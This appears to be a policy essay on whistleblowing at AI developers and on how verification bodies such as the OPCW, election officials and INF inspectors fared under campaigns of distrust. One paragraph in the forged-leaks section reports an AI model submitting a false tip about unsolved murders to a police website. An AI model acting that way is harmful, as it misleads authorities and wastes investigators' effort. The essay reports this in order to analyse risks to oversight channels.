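METR could study Anthropic from the inside only because Anthropic let it in. A whistleblower can speak without permission, though they may lose their job for it. Distrust can keep an insider from speaking at all if they doubt that anyone will listen or protect them. If they do speak, distrust can lead the audience to dismiss the warning. Other people can still see a dismissed warning and argue about it, but usually nobody finds out when an insider decides to stay silent.

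### What makes insiders speak

The US Merit Systems Protection Board asked federal employees what would affect their decision to report wrongdoing. Its report, *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), found that they cared more about whether their agency would act on the report than about any unpleasant consequence for themselves. Saving lives mattered more to them than punishment or reward. Fear of consequences was still realistic, since about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats of reprisals.

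A campaign might therefore silence insiders without frightening them, by convincing them that nobody would act on a report. But people don't always do what they tell a survey they would. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005) pooled 26 samples totaling 18,781 people and found that the features it examined of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to the intention to report than to actual reporting.

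*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light. Of the employees whose names were known, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. That is far more than the third in the federal survey, probably because these employees had publicly accused large companies of serious fraud.

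Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute much of this gap to a law that gives whistleblowers a share of any money the government recovers from a company that cheated it. Such cases are common in health care. The industries differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that insiders speak up more often when an official is ready to receive their evidence and they can be rewarded for providing it.

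Protection from retaliation can offset the effect of distrust on whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer values getting a dangerous flaw fixed at 100 points and their career at 60, and sees a 50% chance that reporting the flaw will end that career. The expected loss is 30 points, so reporting is worthwhile only if the chance that somebody acts on the report is above 30%. An engineer who puts that chance at 40% will report the flaw. If general distrust lowers it to 20%, the engineer will stay silent, unless a law against retaliation halves the expected loss to 15 points.

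Insiders can also be distrustful. Someone at Anthropic who shares Gyges's view of METR might not confide in METR's team there, for fear that a manager would hear about the conversation.

### Where an AI worker can take a concern

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

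California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

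Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. The updates could ease the worry that nothing will happen, as long as they describe something real. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports received, which will give outsiders a first idea of how much employees use the law.

The law's main weakness is that it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and sees something alarming may not qualify, and would then have to rely on older laws about reporting illegal acts.

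The European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool in November 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and the office can ask the sender follow-up questions without learning who they are. The EU's general protections against retaliation were due to cover reports about the AI Act from August 2, 2026. They can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the circumstances give them reason to doubt that an authority will deal with the breach effectively. An employee in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but would probably struggle to enforce those protections against an American employer.

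A third official channel is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. A company that misleads investors about safety may break securities law, and the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

A proposed federal law would go further than SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger from AI, and let those who suffer retaliation seek reinstatement and double back pay.

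| Where the report goes | Who can use it | What it covers | Can the recipient demand documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | Staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | Yes |
| The developer's own anonymous channel | The same staff, at large developers | The same | Yes, if management allows it |
| EU AI Office | People who work with an AI provider | Breaches of the AI Act | Yes |
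| SEC | Anyone | Breaches of securities law | Yes |
| A journalist or social media | Anyone | Anything | No |

Officials who can demand documents only need to find a whistleblower's report plausible enough to ask for a particular file, which will then support the claim or not. People who read a warning on social media can't demand the file, so the warning's effect depends on how much they believe it.

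Public distrust can affect the official routes too. California's attorney general is an elected politician and may hesitate to open an inquiry if voters think AI whistleblowers are frauds. Officials can also fail to act, and when a report is confidential, there is no outside pressure on them to follow up.

### The Coxon case

The best-known warning from an AI insider in 2026 was made outside official channels. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He was leaving the industry. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, so SB 53 might not have covered him even if he had gone to the attorney general.

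Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's argument was more specific than most summaries of it. Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, not that it was fake. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

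Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. That probability is a personal estimate that nobody can check, but it came from a current employee with good reason not to embarrass the company.

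The software blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) says other colleagues called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. *Second Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Quits* (Becker, 2026), on the conservative site RedState, reported another departure by September 12.

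The posts had 169 million views by September 13. Paddo calculated that this was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. A view on X means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, so far fewer people must have read them. News organisations also carried the story to people who don't use X. MPR News, for example, ran the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

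### The attacks on Coxon

Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with Anthropic, called the resignation post a psy-op, one of several such charges that autumn. On September 24, the American technology publication Pirate Wires made a more specific accusation. It said that DEY., a public-relations firm that represents many prominent advocates of AI safety, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any third-party organisation. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the Pirate Wires announcement to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

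Pirate Wires attributed this to unnamed sources. One, whom it described as having direct knowledge, said DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known AI safety advocate, to coincide with Coxon going public. If so, someone at the firm knew about the resignation before it happened, but that would not show that the firm wrote Coxon's posts or gave him his opinions.

Coxon publicly answered questions about his motives with that earlier denial and an account of what leaving had cost him. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon told Axios he had resigned two months before his stock options would have vested. Giving up the stock is some evidence that he is sincere, though he could still be wrong.

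The accusation about DEY. matters more for some of Coxon's claims than others. If he hid the firm's help, people have a reason to doubt what he says about himself, including his independence. What he said about beliefs inside Anthropic depends much less on his word, because Hubinger and Amodei largely confirmed it. Readers can judge for themselves whether it is irresponsible to keep building under those conditions. Professional help is also common among whistleblowers. Frances Haugen, who exposed internal research at Facebook in 2021, had communications advisers.

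An accusation is normally most convincing when the accused admits it. But people who think Anthropic uses fear to sell its models or shape regulation can treat Amodei's agreement as a sign that the resignation was staged. They would probably have taken a denial as a cover-up.

paddo argues that when the chief executive agrees with the whistleblower, the dispute was never about the facts. This may explain why the attacks achieved so little at first. Discrediting Coxon would have removed one witness to something that his former employer had already admitted.

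### What followed

Polls taken after the resignation found widespread worry about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on September 18 that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view.

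It is harder to tell whether Coxon changed anyone's mind. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a rapid increase in concern in a poll that began ten days after the resignation. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The results could both be right, since daily life and human extinction are different subjects. Recent incidents caused by OpenAI's agents may also have raised concern.

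The YouGov poll also found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Musk, Trump and Sacks, who all made psy-op charges about AI's critics, have more influence among Republicans. Their charges may have contributed to the gap, but a single poll can't show whether the gap existed before they made them.

The political response was unusually quick. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported on September 12 that Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were all backing a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block any model that posed a catastrophic risk, such as help with biological weapons. Cruz's support was the most surprising, because he had tried to stop states from regulating AI and lost the vote 99 to 1.

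The News International gives Hubinger much of the credit. Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Leike had all raised the alarm since 2023 without getting Congress to act, but none of them had a senior colleague confirm the warning within hours. This explanation is plausible, but four days is very little time to write a bill and find sponsors from both parties, so the senators had probably been working on it already. The bill may also never become law. The News International counted more than 150 AI bills in one recent Congress, none of which passed.

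Legislators also had reason to think that voters would support such a bill. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies, so at least 60% held both views.

The case shows that a warning can still be heard despite loud and prominent dismissal. But it is weak evidence about whistleblowing in general, because it was an unusually easy case for the audience. Coxon gave a public warning and disclosed no documents, so nobody had to take his word for a hidden fact.

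The case would be harder if an engineer said that a company had hidden a failed safety test, the company denied it, and no colleague would speak. The engineer would then need documents. Haugen copied thousands of pages and gave them to the SEC and *The Wall Street Journal*, and Facebook mostly disputed what the documents meant, not whether they were genuine. A developer today could more easily dismiss a leaked test report as the output of a language model, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

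Audiences should still examine what insiders tell them, because insiders can be mistaken or dishonest. Insiders can also turn against the people doing the checking, as some inspectors did after the Douma chemical weapons investigation in Syria.

### Forged leaks and overloaded inboxes

Journalists who look for outside experts already encounter sources who don't exist. In *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*, Waugh (2026) reported that a service connecting journalists with sources was struggling to remove machine-written material, and that three more widely published experts promoted by the public-relations industry appeared not to exist. Two months later, in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, Waugh (2026) described an invented expert whom an art-materials website had presented as its expert in residence.

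These fakes seem to be about publicity, and they could have appeared without anyone wanting the public to distrust experts. But the same tools could produce an invented AI engineer with a plausible career and a folder of forged test results. Someone who wanted to discredit whistleblowers could send the folder to a newspaper and expose it as fake after publication. The newspaper would then have good reason to be more suspicious of the next leak, even if it was real.

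Editors may also respond by ignoring strangers. Press Gazette's *AI hoaxer, a fake X account and the case of Margaux Blanchard* quotes Steve Dinneen, the editor of *City AM Magazine*, who had received a pitch from Blanchard, a supposed freelance writer. Dinneen said his open calls for ideas brought in "waves of unusable stuff", most of it written by people, and that AI made the sorting even harder. He said this pushed him back towards people he had worked with before. That is sensible for a magazine, but the same habit would work against whistleblowers, most of whom have never contacted a journalist before.

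The signal-detection model shows how much volume alone could damage an official channel. Suppose an office receives 100 reports a month, of which 10 are true, and its staff can tell true from false with a d′ of 2. If they lean towards neither belief nor doubt, they follow up about 23 reports, including 8 of the 10 true ones. If 900 more false reports then arrive each month and the office can still follow up only 23, the staff have to require stronger evidence, and they follow up fewer than 5 of the true ones. If the false reports are also more convincing, so that d′ falls to 1, they follow up only 1 or 2. In both cases the staff miss most of the true reports, even if they trust whistleblowers as much as before.

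This calculation assumes that someone has time to read all 1,000 reports. Software could do the first reading, but a filter that looks for machine-written text might reject reports from real insiders who used a chatbot to disguise their writing style.

A false report can enter an official channel without anyone intending an attack. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Fortune reported in October that the tip had been marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The tip did little harm, and the spam label suggests that the site's defences worked. But the police depended on Anthropic to tell them where the tip came from, which took two months, and someone who deliberately sent thousands of false tips would have no reason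 to tell them.

A forged memo is most dangerous to a journalist, who usually can't make the company produce the original. An official with the power to demand documents can compare the memo with the company's copy, provided the company hasn't altered or deleted it. Flooding is a bigger danger to the official, who may never reach the real memo. Fact-checkers targeted by Operation Overload coped partly by sharing examples of the fake messages, and government offices could do the same.

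Questioning the source also helps, and the EU tool makes this possible by allowing anonymous replies. Someone who really works at a developer can usually explain who ran a test and where the results are stored, while a forger has to keep inventing details that investigators might check. But a forger can use a language model to invent answers, so the most useful questions are those whose answers an official can compare with the company's records.

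Requiring people to prove where they work would stop most fakes, but it would also discourage insiders who fear retaliation. One compromise is to have a lawyer check the insider's identity and keep it secret. The SEC already requires anonymous whistleblowers to have a lawyer if they want a reward. A similar rule for reports about AI would keep out most machine-written ones but would also exclude insiders who can't find a lawyer they trust or can afford.

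## How have other verification bodies fared under the same attack?

No AI evaluator has yet faced years of organised efforts to cast doubt on its work, but others who check disputed facts have. Chemical weapons inspectors, American election officials and inspectors under a nuclear arms treaty all kept working, and governments or courts acted on their findings. Scientists who linked smoking to cancer waited decades for strong regulation, and some groups that studied online misinformation shrank or closed.

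### The Salisbury poisoning

On March 4, 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England, and his daughter Yulia. British scientists identified the poison as Novichok, a nerve agent developed by the Soviet Union, and on March 12 Prime Minister Theresa May accused Russia. Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the international ban on such weapons, to check the finding. The OPCW's inspectors took their own samples, and its laboratories confirmed it in April.

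Meanwhile, the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik published 735 articles about the case in four weeks. Ramsay and Robertshaw, in *Weaponising news*, counted 138 separate narratives in them, many of which contradicted one another. New narratives often followed Western announcements. After May's speech, for example, a flurry of articles disputed where Novichok came from or whether it existed.

The coverage was less chaotic than one might expect from 138 narratives. King's College London's summary of *Weaponising news* lists 32 of them under the response of Britain and its allies, so not all were rival theories about the culprit. The most common pro-Russian messages were also compatible with each other: the West had refused Russia's offers to cooperate, there was no proof, and the accusation was motivated by hatred of Russia.

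The BBC's *Sergei Skripal and the Russian disinformation game* raised the fear that some people might start to doubt whether any version of events was reliable. Polls suggest that few people in Britain did. In April 2018, YouGov found that 75% of Britons thought the Russian state was responsible for poisoning Skripal, 5% thought it was not, and 19% didn't know. In Germany 58% blamed Russia, and in France 52% did.

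Russians answered very differently in a survey by the Levada Center, a Russian pollster, which The Moscow Times covered in *Only 3% of Russians Believe Moscow Was Behind Skripal Attack, Poll Says* (2018). According to Interfax's *Third of Russians aware of Skripal case blame British security services*, 28% of those who knew of the case blamed British security services, and more than half said anyone could have done it.

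People who had given up on sorting out the stories would be likely to say "Anyone could have done it," but that is also a safe answer to give a stranger who asks about your government's crimes. Volkov (2018) wrote that polls like this suggest only "at first glance" that Russians accept the official account. The 138 narratives were also in English, so they can't explain what most Russians thought.

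Governments acted despite the doubt. By the end of March, more than 20 countries had expelled over 100 Russian diplomats. But the OPCW had not yet reported, so these governments were relying more on Britain's evidence and their own intelligence services than on the inspectors.

Russia also used the OPCW's secrecy against it. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026), a blog post hostile to the OPCW's critics, recounts how Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, read aloud from a confidential laboratory report. The report mentioned traces of BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people, and Lavrov suggested that BZ had poisoned the Skripals. A few days later, the OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample it had included to check the laboratory's work. The detail Lavrov quoted was true, but nobody outside the OPCW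 could see why it was misleading until the OPCW revealed how its quality control worked.

### Douma

The OPCW came under much more pressure over its inquiry into Douma, a Syrian town then held by rebels, because some of the critics were its own inspectors. On April 7, 2018, dozens of people died there in an apartment building with a gas cylinder on its roof. A second cylinder lay on a bed in another building. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syria a week later, before any inspector had reached the site. Syria and its ally Russia said that rescue workers had staged the attack.

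In March 2019, the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used as a weapon. It had no mandate to say who had used it. Two months later, a group that defended the Syrian government published a leaked study by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer. Henderson thought the gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft.

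The other main dissenter was Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had written much of the mission's first draft. Whelan (2026) complains that the final report left out the opinion of German toxicologists, who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. He says it also left out the finding that levels of certain chlorinated chemicals at the site were no higher than in nature. Whelan believes including this evidence would have reversed the report's conclusion.

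Whelan tried to raise this inside the organisation. Two former colleagues passed one of his messages to a senior official, who replied that the director-general's instructions were "to not engage with this person". ScheerPost's *OPCW confirms it buried critical evidence in Syria chemical weapons probe* (2026), which takes Whelan's side, reports that the OPCW has since admitted withholding the Germans' input and the fact that it had consulted them. The OPCW keeps its experts anonymous to protect them, which is a good reason not to name the toxicologists but doesn't explain why it left out their views.

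Others used the leaks to claim far more than the dissenters had shown. Henderson had written only about probabilities, but the group that published his study called it proof "beyond reasonable doubt" that the attack was staged. Russia may have had the study before the public did. Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 2* (2020) found that parts of a critique Russia sent to the OPCW in April 2019 were remarkably similar to Henderson's still unpublished text.

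The organisation first looked for the leakers. The OPCW (2020) found that two former officials, "Inspectors A and B", had failed to protect confidential information. Its director-general, Fernando Arias, told member states that the two were not whistleblowers and that their conclusions were wrong. Neither the finding nor his statement answered Henderson's engineering analysis or the toxicologists' opinion.

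The OPCW (2023) gave a fuller answer when it published the findings of a separate team with a mandate to identify attackers. The team reviewed 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples, and one of its experts simulated almost 80,000 paths that a falling cylinder could take. The team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, and that chlorine from the one on the roof had killed 43 people. The table compares the dissenters' main points with the team's findings.

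| Dissenters' point | The 2023 team's finding |
|---|---|
| The damage does not fit a drop from the air | Henderson assumed a drop of at least 500 metres without saying why; a drop from about 175 metres fits the damage at both buildings |
| One cylinder could not have passed through the hole in the roof with its valve intact | With its fittings, it was 1.5 cm longer than the hole before impact, but about 16 cm shorter than the hole afterwards |
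| The chlorinated chemicals were at natural levels | Levels were highest near the cylinder, and a control sample taken 20 metres from the building had none; two chemicals found together in pine-type wood point to chlorine gas |
| Toxicologists had ruled out chlorine as the cause of death | A toxicologist new to the case found the symptoms consistent with a large, sudden dose; in computer models, the gas reached lethal levels on every floor within three minutes |

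The answers about the cylinders and the chemicals are strong because they address the dissenters' actual arguments. The last row is weaker. The toxicology section explains why so many people could have died before they got out, but it never mentions the German opinion, an omission that someone who already suspected a cover-up would notice.

The team also had gaps in its evidence that it could not fill. Syria refused it access to the sites. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that an airstrike had destroyed the two cylinders, which had been in Syrian custody. *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled*, a paper critical of the OPCW, had called for an independent panel to examine those cylinders. Their destruction made that impossible, which hurt honest doubters as much as it hurt the OPCW.

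After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, two doctors and a nurse who had treated the victims told AFP that officials had forced them to deny the attack (*Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony*, 2024). In 2018 Syria had taken them to The Hague to repeat the denial to the OPCW's members. Their retraction gave anyone convinced by that testimony good reason to change their mind, but it came six years later.

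Whelan then won a case against the OPCW at an international employment tribunal. Almassian reports in *Whistleblower Vindicated* that the judges set aside the sanctions against Whelan and awarded him €20,000 in damages because the OPCW had not properly told him what he was accused of. Whelan's supporters, including Almassian, called this a vindication, but Almassian accepts that the tribunal did not rule on the evidence about Douma. The finding that the OPCW treated a critic unfairly is a reason to trust its management less, but it has no bearing on the physical evidence.

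The OPCW answers to member governments, so public belief about Douma had little effect on whether it could carry on. In June 2018, over Russia's objections, its members gave it the power to assign blame for attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights because of attacks other than Douma. Since March 2025, inspectors have visited more than 20 suspected sites with the new Syrian government's help, and they are going through over 50,000 pages of its predecessor's documents. In July, Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026) that 66 countries had co-sponsored the decision, which suggests that member governments still trust the organisation.

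### The 2020 American election

Paper ballots let officials recheck the 2020 presidential election results in states where President Trump and his allies alleged fraud. Georgia counted about five million ballots three times, once by hand, and Joe Biden won each time by roughly 12,000 votes. Trump's campaign paid for a recount in Wisconsin's two largest Democratic counties, which added 87 votes to Biden's lead. Trump and his allies also filed more than 60 lawsuits and lost nearly all of them.

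Republicans in Arizona's state senate went further and had people who doubted the 2020 result run a recount. They hired Cyber Ninjas, a company with no experience of auditing elections, whose chief executive had shared claims of fraud. Trump's supporters paid for most of it. Workers counted nearly 2.1 million ballots from Maricopa County by hand, and in September 2021 the company reported 99 more votes for Biden and 261 fewer for Trump than in the official result.

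This should have settled the matter for anyone who doubted the count only because they distrusted the people counting. But Cyber Ninjas also questioned tens of thousands of ballots. Although county officials rebutted these questions, anyone who wanted to keep doubting could cite them and ignore the total. *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (Nyhan, Stainfield and Weaver, 2024) reports that two-thirds of Republicans still rejected Biden's victory in June 2024. Surveys suggest that most of them meant it and weren't just expressing loyalty to Trump.

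The recounts still served their legal purpose. Judges had to rule on the lawsuits and state officials had to certify a winner by fixed dates, and almost all of them relied on the counts. Georgia's officials did not need Trump's voters to agree. But election workers received threats, and a crowd that believed the fraud claims stormed the Capitol.

Distrust of elections also depends heavily on who loses. After George W. Bush's victory in 2004, 37% of Democrats attributed it to fraud, and 36% of Republicans said the same of Barack Obama's in 2012. When Trump won in 2024, Pew found that more than nine in ten of his voters thought officials had run the election well, compared with about two in ten after he lost in 2020. Few of the people and procedures had changed in between, so most of these voters had distrusted the unwelcome result more than elections themselves.

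Experiments on correcting false claims about elections show that general confidence is hard to rebuild. Nyhan and colleagues reviewed nine attempts, most of which used mock news articles. Five of the six attempts to correct a specific belief at least partly succeeded. Eight of the nine also raised confidence in elections on at least one measure, but only two did so on every measure, and the gains in general confidence mostly faded. None of the nine backfired. Republicans responded best when other Republicans delivered the correction. In a separate survey, 45% of those who doubted Biden's win said they would accept it if Trump conceded, more than for any other scenario.

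Unlike those experiments, which tested corrections, *Trust in the Count* (Jaffe et al., 2024) tested audits, by describing imaginary ones to Americans. How officials carried out an audit, including who ran it and how they announced the result, affected confidence more than the size of the error it found. Together with the Arizona case, this suggests that a well-run audit can reassure people who are undecided but is unlikely to change the minds of those who aren't.

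### Tobacco

Doubt did far more damage to the science of smoking. Studies in Britain and the United States linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1950. In January 1954, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused cancer and promised to pay for research into the question.

Tobacco companies kept calling for more research for decades. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson explained the strategy in a memo: "Doubt is our product." The companies did not have to convince people that cigarettes were safe, because the impression that scientists were still arguing gave smokers a reason to put off quitting and politicians a reason to put off regulating.

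Most Americans still came to believe that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. In Gallup's polls, the share who thought so rose from about four in ten in 1954 to about seven in ten in 1969. Politicians acted more slowly. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and cigarette packets carried a mild warning from 1966, but Congress did not let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes until 2009.

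The delay was possible because the law allowed companies to sell cigarettes unless somebody showed that they should stop, and no official had to decide by a certain date. Courts eventually changed this because they could make the companies hand over internal documents. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the industry had deceived the public for half a century.

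The companies, however, attacked one scientific finding rather than spreading generalized distrust. They relied on science's good reputation to do it, by funding researchers and asking for better evidence. Their success shows that a developer who wanted to delay action on a dangerous AI system could do a great deal of harm without making anyone distrust evaluators in general.

### Misinformation researchers

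Researchers who study false claims online suffered the most direct losses. In 2020, several American research groups, led by Stanford University and the University of Washington, formed the Election Integrity Partnership. It tracked rumours about that year's election and reported some posts to social media companies. Critics later called it part of a "censorship industrial complex".

The critics' charge is serious. The US Constitution forbids the government to suppress lawful speech, and the critics say officials got around this by working with researchers, who flagged posts to companies, which then removed them under government pressure. Some of those posts were lawful opinions, and some concerned questions scientists had not settled. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana agreed that officials had probably broken the law, and an appeals court upheld part of the ruling. The Supreme Court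 threw the case out in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials had harmed them, so it never decided whether the pressure was legal. Later that year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that the Biden administration had been wrong to press the company over posts about COVID-19.

The researchers reply that studying public posts and telling a company about them is also free speech, and that the company decides what to do. Critics had claimed that the partnership censored 22 million tweets. Jankowicz told the British Parliament in *Written evidence submitted by Nina Jankowicz* (2025) that this was the number the partnership had tracked. It had flagged 2,890 of those tweets as likely breaches of Twitter's rules, and Twitter took no action on nearly two-thirds of the flagged tweets.

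These figures refute the claim about 22 million tweets. But Twitter did act on roughly a thousand of the flagged tweets, and someone who thinks that no group with government ties should report lawful speech will still object. Jankowicz was also a target of the campaign. In 2022 she led the Department of Homeland Security's new Disinformation Governance Board, which opponents called a "Ministry of Truth" within hours of its launch. The board had no budget and no other full-time staff, and the department closed it within months.

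Other closures followed. The Stanford Internet Observatory lost most of its staff in 2024, after congressional investigations and lawsuits. Stanford denied that outside pressure was the reason and said the observatory's founding grants were running out. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 when Congress did not renew it. Jankowicz says harassment has frightened off donors, and that other researchers are wondering whether the work is worth the risk to their families. However, the University of Washington's centre has continued to operate.

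Most Americans' opinion of the researchers probably made little difference here. A hostile congressional committee could demand their documents and interview them for hours, and from January 2025 a hostile administration controlled federal grants. The researchers had no legal powers, relied on social media companies for data, and produced findings that nobody had to act on. AI evaluators outside government are in much the same position.

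### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 began with more distrust than any of the other cases. The United States and the Soviet Union each assumed the other would cheat if it could. The treaty required very little trust between them, although President Reagan liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust, but verify".

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side listed its missiles and their locations. The other side's inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction, and could at first make up to 20 short-notice visits a year. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile that partly resembled a banned one,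 so the Americans X-rayed the containers leaving it to check what was inside. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

Distrust made this system stricter, because neither government would have signed without inspections. They still reached an agreement because each wanted the other's missiles gone and neither had to believe anything its own inspectors had not seen.

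The treaty's inspection rights expired in 2001, after the missiles were gone. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new missile that broke the ban. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. Much of the American evidence came from secret intelligence, and inspectors no longer had the right to check on site. The two governments argued for five years without settling the dispute, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

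### What went with survival

The table sets the cases side by side.

| Case | Legal authority | Physical evidence | Who examined it | Who had to decide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salisbury | Treaty | Blood and site samples | British and OPCW laboratories | Governments, with no deadline | Governments acted within weeks |
| Douma | Treaty, but Syria refused access | Samples; cylinders later lost | Several laboratories and experts, all hired by the OPCW | Member states, with no deadline | Blame assigned after nearly five years |
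| 2020 election | State and federal law | Paper ballots | Officials of both parties, courts, Trump's own supporters | Courts and officials, by fixed dates | Result stood; many voters unconvinced |
| Tobacco | Little until the courts stepped in | Patients, animal tests | Scientists in many countries | Nobody, for decades | Strong regulation delayed for decades |
| Misinformation research | None | Posts, partly under companies' control | A few groups that often worked together | Nobody | Several groups closed or shrank |
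| INF Treaty, to 2001 | Treaty | Missiles | Two rival governments | Both governments, by fixed dates | Missiles destroyed |

Good evidence and many examiners were not enough to defeat the attack, since the case against smoking had both and action still took decades. Legal authority and an audience that had to decide were better predictors of how a body fared. Doubt is most useful to people who gain from delay, so it is much less useful when the law sets a deadline. Georgia's officials had to certify the election by a set date even if some voters were still unsure, while Congress had no deadline for acting on cigarettes and could wait for more research.

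Having several examiners helped most when they were rivals. Soviet and American inspectors had no reason to cover for one another, and Trump's supporters had no reason to invent votes for Biden. The OPCW consulted ten outside experts on Douma, but it chose and paid them all, so anyone who suspected the OPCW could suspect them too. Physical evidence mattered because people could re-examine it. Once the Douma cylinders were gone, people could argue about them only from the records.

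Six well-known cases can't prove much, though. Governments tend to create legal powers for matters they already take seriously, such as elections and nuclear missiles, and might have acted on the findings even without those powers. The misinformation researchers also faced something worse than doubt, because their opponents won control of the government that funded them. And a body that survived the attack may still have been harmed by it. The answer about Douma took five years, and by then some of the people who would have wanted it had probably stopped listening.

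AI is harder to verify than most of these subjects in three ways. The first is that private companies own the most advanced AI models and mostly decide what evaluators see. The INF Treaty worked because governments owned the missiles and could promise to open their own bases.

AI also changes much faster than the things these other bodies verified. A paper ballot does not change between counts, and the missiles at a Soviet base did not change between inspections. METR needed eleven weeks to assess the pace of research at Anthropic. If a dispute over one AI model lasted as long as the one over Douma, the developer would have replaced the model many times before the dispute ended.

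Finally, much of the evidence is secret, as it was at the OPCW. Lavrov and the Douma leakers both drew on confidential material that outsiders could not put in context, and Anthropic's redactions leave METR open to the same attack. Anyone who obtained part of the redacted evidence could quote its most awkward line, and METR might not be allowed to publish the rest.

AI is easier to verify in one respect. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so two rival examiners can run the same test on it years later, which nobody could do with a spent gas cylinder. But if the developer deletes that copy after a damning test, people can only argue over the evaluator's notes.

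## What would let findings stand without general trust?

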